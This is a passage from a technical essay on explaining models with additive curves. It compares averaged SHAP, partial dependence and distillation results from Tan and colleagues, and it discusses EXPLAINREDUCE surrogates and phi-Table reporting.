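to the expected squared error. The 1 is the interaction that the sum lacks at the new input, and the second term comes from the shares of interactions that the donors bring with them. In the toy model, where $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $s = 2$, the error is 1.5 with one random donor per feature and approaches 1 with many. Since an interaction involves at least two features, even a single donor raises the squared error to at most 1.5 times that of the best additive fit.

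None of this holds when features are dependent. Suppose (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common and (1,1) never occurs. The toy model then outputs 0 for every input that occurs.

| Input | Model output | Averaged SHAP | Centred partial dependence | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.67 | −0.89 | 0 |

Interventional SHAP and partial dependence both run the model on (1,1), an input that does not occur, and the model's output of 4 there affects their curves. The best additive fit uses only the inputs that occur and reproduces the model's output exactly on all of them.

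The methods give different results here because the model has an interaction and the features are dependent. If there were no interaction, interventional SHAP and partial dependence would recover the model's terms despite the dependence.

### Averaged contributions for neural networks

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, tested such curves on real data. They trained a neural network with two layers of 512 units on each of five datasets and used several methods to get one curve per feature. Then they added up the curves to predict the network's outputs on test data.

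For SHAP, each curve gives the average SHAP value at every value of the feature. A second method averages gradient × input in the same way, and a third uses partial dependence. The paper's own proposal, distillation, trains an additive model to imitate the network's outputs, with curves built from either small trees or smooth splines. The table gives the root mean squared error against the network's outputs.

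| Method | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradient × input | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Distillation, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distillation, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The errors are only comparable within a column. They are in the units of the predicted quantity for bikes and loans, and in log-odds for the other three datasets. Errors of 0.16 on FICO and 4.83 on loans therefore do not by themselves show that the FICO network is 30 times easier to explain.

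The methods hardly differ on FICO. Tan and colleagues observe that many of the curves there are almost straight lines. All of these methods recover a linear model, even when the features are dependent, so their results have little room to differ on a nearly linear one.

On the loan data, averaged SHAP has 2.8 times the error of distillation. Tan and colleagues say the gap arises because only distillation is trained to match the network. That is true on every dataset, so it can't explain why the gap is so large on this one.

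Interactions alone cannot explain it either. If the features were independent, even using one donor per feature would raise the root mean squared error by at most 22% over the best additive fit. Inaccurate SHAP values may contribute, but partial dependence doesn't use SHAP values and still has more than twice the error of distillation. The most likely cause is that the features are dependent and the network gives extreme outputs for combinations that never occur, as in the example with (1,1).

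Results from a second network support this explanation. Tan and colleagues also trained a small network with a single layer of eight units on the same loan data. For this network, averaged SHAP had an error of 1.28 and distillation had an error of about 1.15. The dependence between the features is the same for both networks, so the bigger network's large gap must depend on what that network learned. Nobody has checked directly whether its outputs on unrealistic inputs cause the gap.

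The bike data show the opposite pattern. SHAP, partial dependence and distillation have similar errors, but all three fit poorly. We would expect this if the strongest interactions are between independent features. The hour of the day and whether it is a working day are a good candidate. They interact because rush hours matter on working days, and they are independent because every day has the same hours.

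### The final version of the study

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) published the final version in 2023 under a new title, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. It compares the methods by how well their curves predict the true labels, and its main results no longer include the errors in predicting the network's output. On the loan labels, the errors are 5.10 for averaged SHAP, 6.04 for averaged gradients, 4.31 for partial dependence and about 2.35 for distillation. The earlier version already contained these figures, so they confirm the ranking but are not a new test.

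The final version adds a comparison with a sparse linear model trained to imitate the loan network. This model has an error of 3.45, so it predicts loan scores better than the averaged SHAP curves do. On FICO, the same kind of model is nearly as good as the network, which supports the explanation that the network is almost linear there.

Before averaging, the SHAP values of each loan add up to a prediction with an error of 1.99, close to the network's own 1.91, as local accuracy guarantees. The error rises to 5.10 because the contributions are then used on inputs other than the ones they came from.

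A method can predict labels well without matching the network. On FICO, the distilled splines rank cases slightly better than the network they imitate (an AUC of 79.51% against 79.37%), so they must differ from it somewhere. AUC can also be high when errors are large. For the small network on the Magic data, averaged gradients had an AUC of 84.5% but missed the network's outputs by 35.4, compared with 1.3 for SHAP. The error was this large because 16 gradients were enormous.

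To see what happens to interactions, Tan and colleagues trained a network on a known function with eight relevant features, all independent. Averaged SHAP, partial dependence and distillation gave similar curves, as the theory predicts. One interaction, $x_1x_2$, did not appear in the curves because it averages to zero for every value of either feature. Another, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ for a given $x_4$, which appeared as a peak in the curve for $x_4$.

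They also tested dependent features by doubling the number of rented bikes whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees. After they retrained the network, a bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. They concluded that additive explanations spread effects over correlated features. But the network may have learned to use both features, in which case the bump for "feeling temperature" correctly describes the model.

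Even an accurate average can be wrong for individuals. In the earlier version, all the methods showed the network's output on FICO rising with the number of months since a person's most recent credit account was opened, although it was supposed to fall. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing the feature directly, and the output rose in 70% of cases. The curves had revealed a real problem, but a prediction based on them would have been wrong about the direction for many of the remaining cases.

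People also find the arithmetic hard. In a user study, participants had to work out how predicted bike demand at 11 o'clock changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees. Only 33% of those who saw five additive curves got it right, compared with 83% of those who saw a linear equation with two features. The question specified the hour, but additive curves give the same answer for every hour. Each group had about a dozen people or fewer.

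### Dividing the inputs into regions

A model that is not additive as a whole may be additive within parts of the input space. For example, Amoukou and Brunel's switch model outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. Over all inputs, the averaged SHAP values give each of these four features half its value, and their sum explains half of the output's variance. If we compute SHAP values separately for $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_6 > 0$, with reference cases from the same region, the contributions are exact and we can exchange them freely within each region.

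The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of interactions. A sum of ten products like $4x_1x_2$, each with its own pair of binary features, is additive only in regions that fix at least one feature of every pair. Covering all inputs takes at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such regions.

### Adding pairs to the curves

For a sum of products, adding the interactions to the explanation is much more efficient. Ten terms for pairs are enough in the example above. Tan and colleagues added pairs to their distilled trees. The error on the bike labels fell from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network itself. On loans it fell from 2.35 to 2.13. On the other three datasets the pairs made almost no difference.

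The SHAP values of an additive model with pairs take little computation. The SHAP values of a sum are the sums of the SHAP values of its terms, and a term with two features requires evaluating only four sets. With 12 features, as in the bike data, there are at most 66 such pairs, whereas the general formula requires evaluating 4,096 sets. But these are the SHAP values of the additive model, and they may be far from those of the network it imitates if the two models differ on unrealistic inputs, even if they agree on all the data.

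### Reusing whole explanations

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, avoid mixing numbers from different explanations. They start from a large set of local surrogates and look for a few that work for many inputs. A surrogate covers an input if its prediction there differs from the model's by no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a selection $P$ of surrogates $g_i$ and $n$ inputs, the coverage is

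$$C(P, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in P} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \,\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

Finding the best selection of a given size is computationally hard, so the procedure adds one surrogate at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. This always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Other versions minimise the average error or balance error against coverage.

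Two surrogates are enough to cover all four inputs of the toy model. If its formula accepts any numbers as inputs, the gradient at (1,1) gives the surrogate $-4 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$, which is exact at all four inputs except (0,0). The gradient at (0,0) gives the constant 0, which is exact at all four except (1,1).

Seppäläinen and colleagues report that as few as five surrogates can faithfully reproduce the model on many problems, and that the procedure is competitive with other ways of combining explanations. The procedure works for SHAP only if the SHAP values are first converted into a function that can make predictions.

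Coverage is a lenient measure, because for each input it uses whichever surrogate comes closest to the model's output. Predicting a new input requires choosing a surrogate without knowing that output. Two surrogates, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 4, would also cover every input of the toy model, although neither uses the features. High coverage is useful only with a reliable rule for choosing the surrogate.

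### Reporting how much is missing

*φ-Table* ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP value, keeps the top ones, and fits a single linear function of these to the model's outputs, without trying to recover the whole model. The table lists each feature's importance and coefficient with a margin of error. It also gives the share of the output's variance that the linear function explains, and a score for how much the coefficients change across resamples of the data.

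The paper shows why the ranking alone is not enough with an example of the form

$$f = a(X_1^2 - 1) + cX_2,$$

where both features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_1$ is symmetric. With $a = c = 1$ and normally distributed features, $X_1$ has the higher average absolute SHAP value (0.97 against 0.80), but its linear coefficient is zero because the output rises equally in both directions.

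This model is additive, so interventional SHAP values from different inputs would add up to exact predictions. The linear function explains only a third of the variance. The table would include that figure next to the coefficients, but averaged SHAP curves have no such figure unless someone runs the recombination test.
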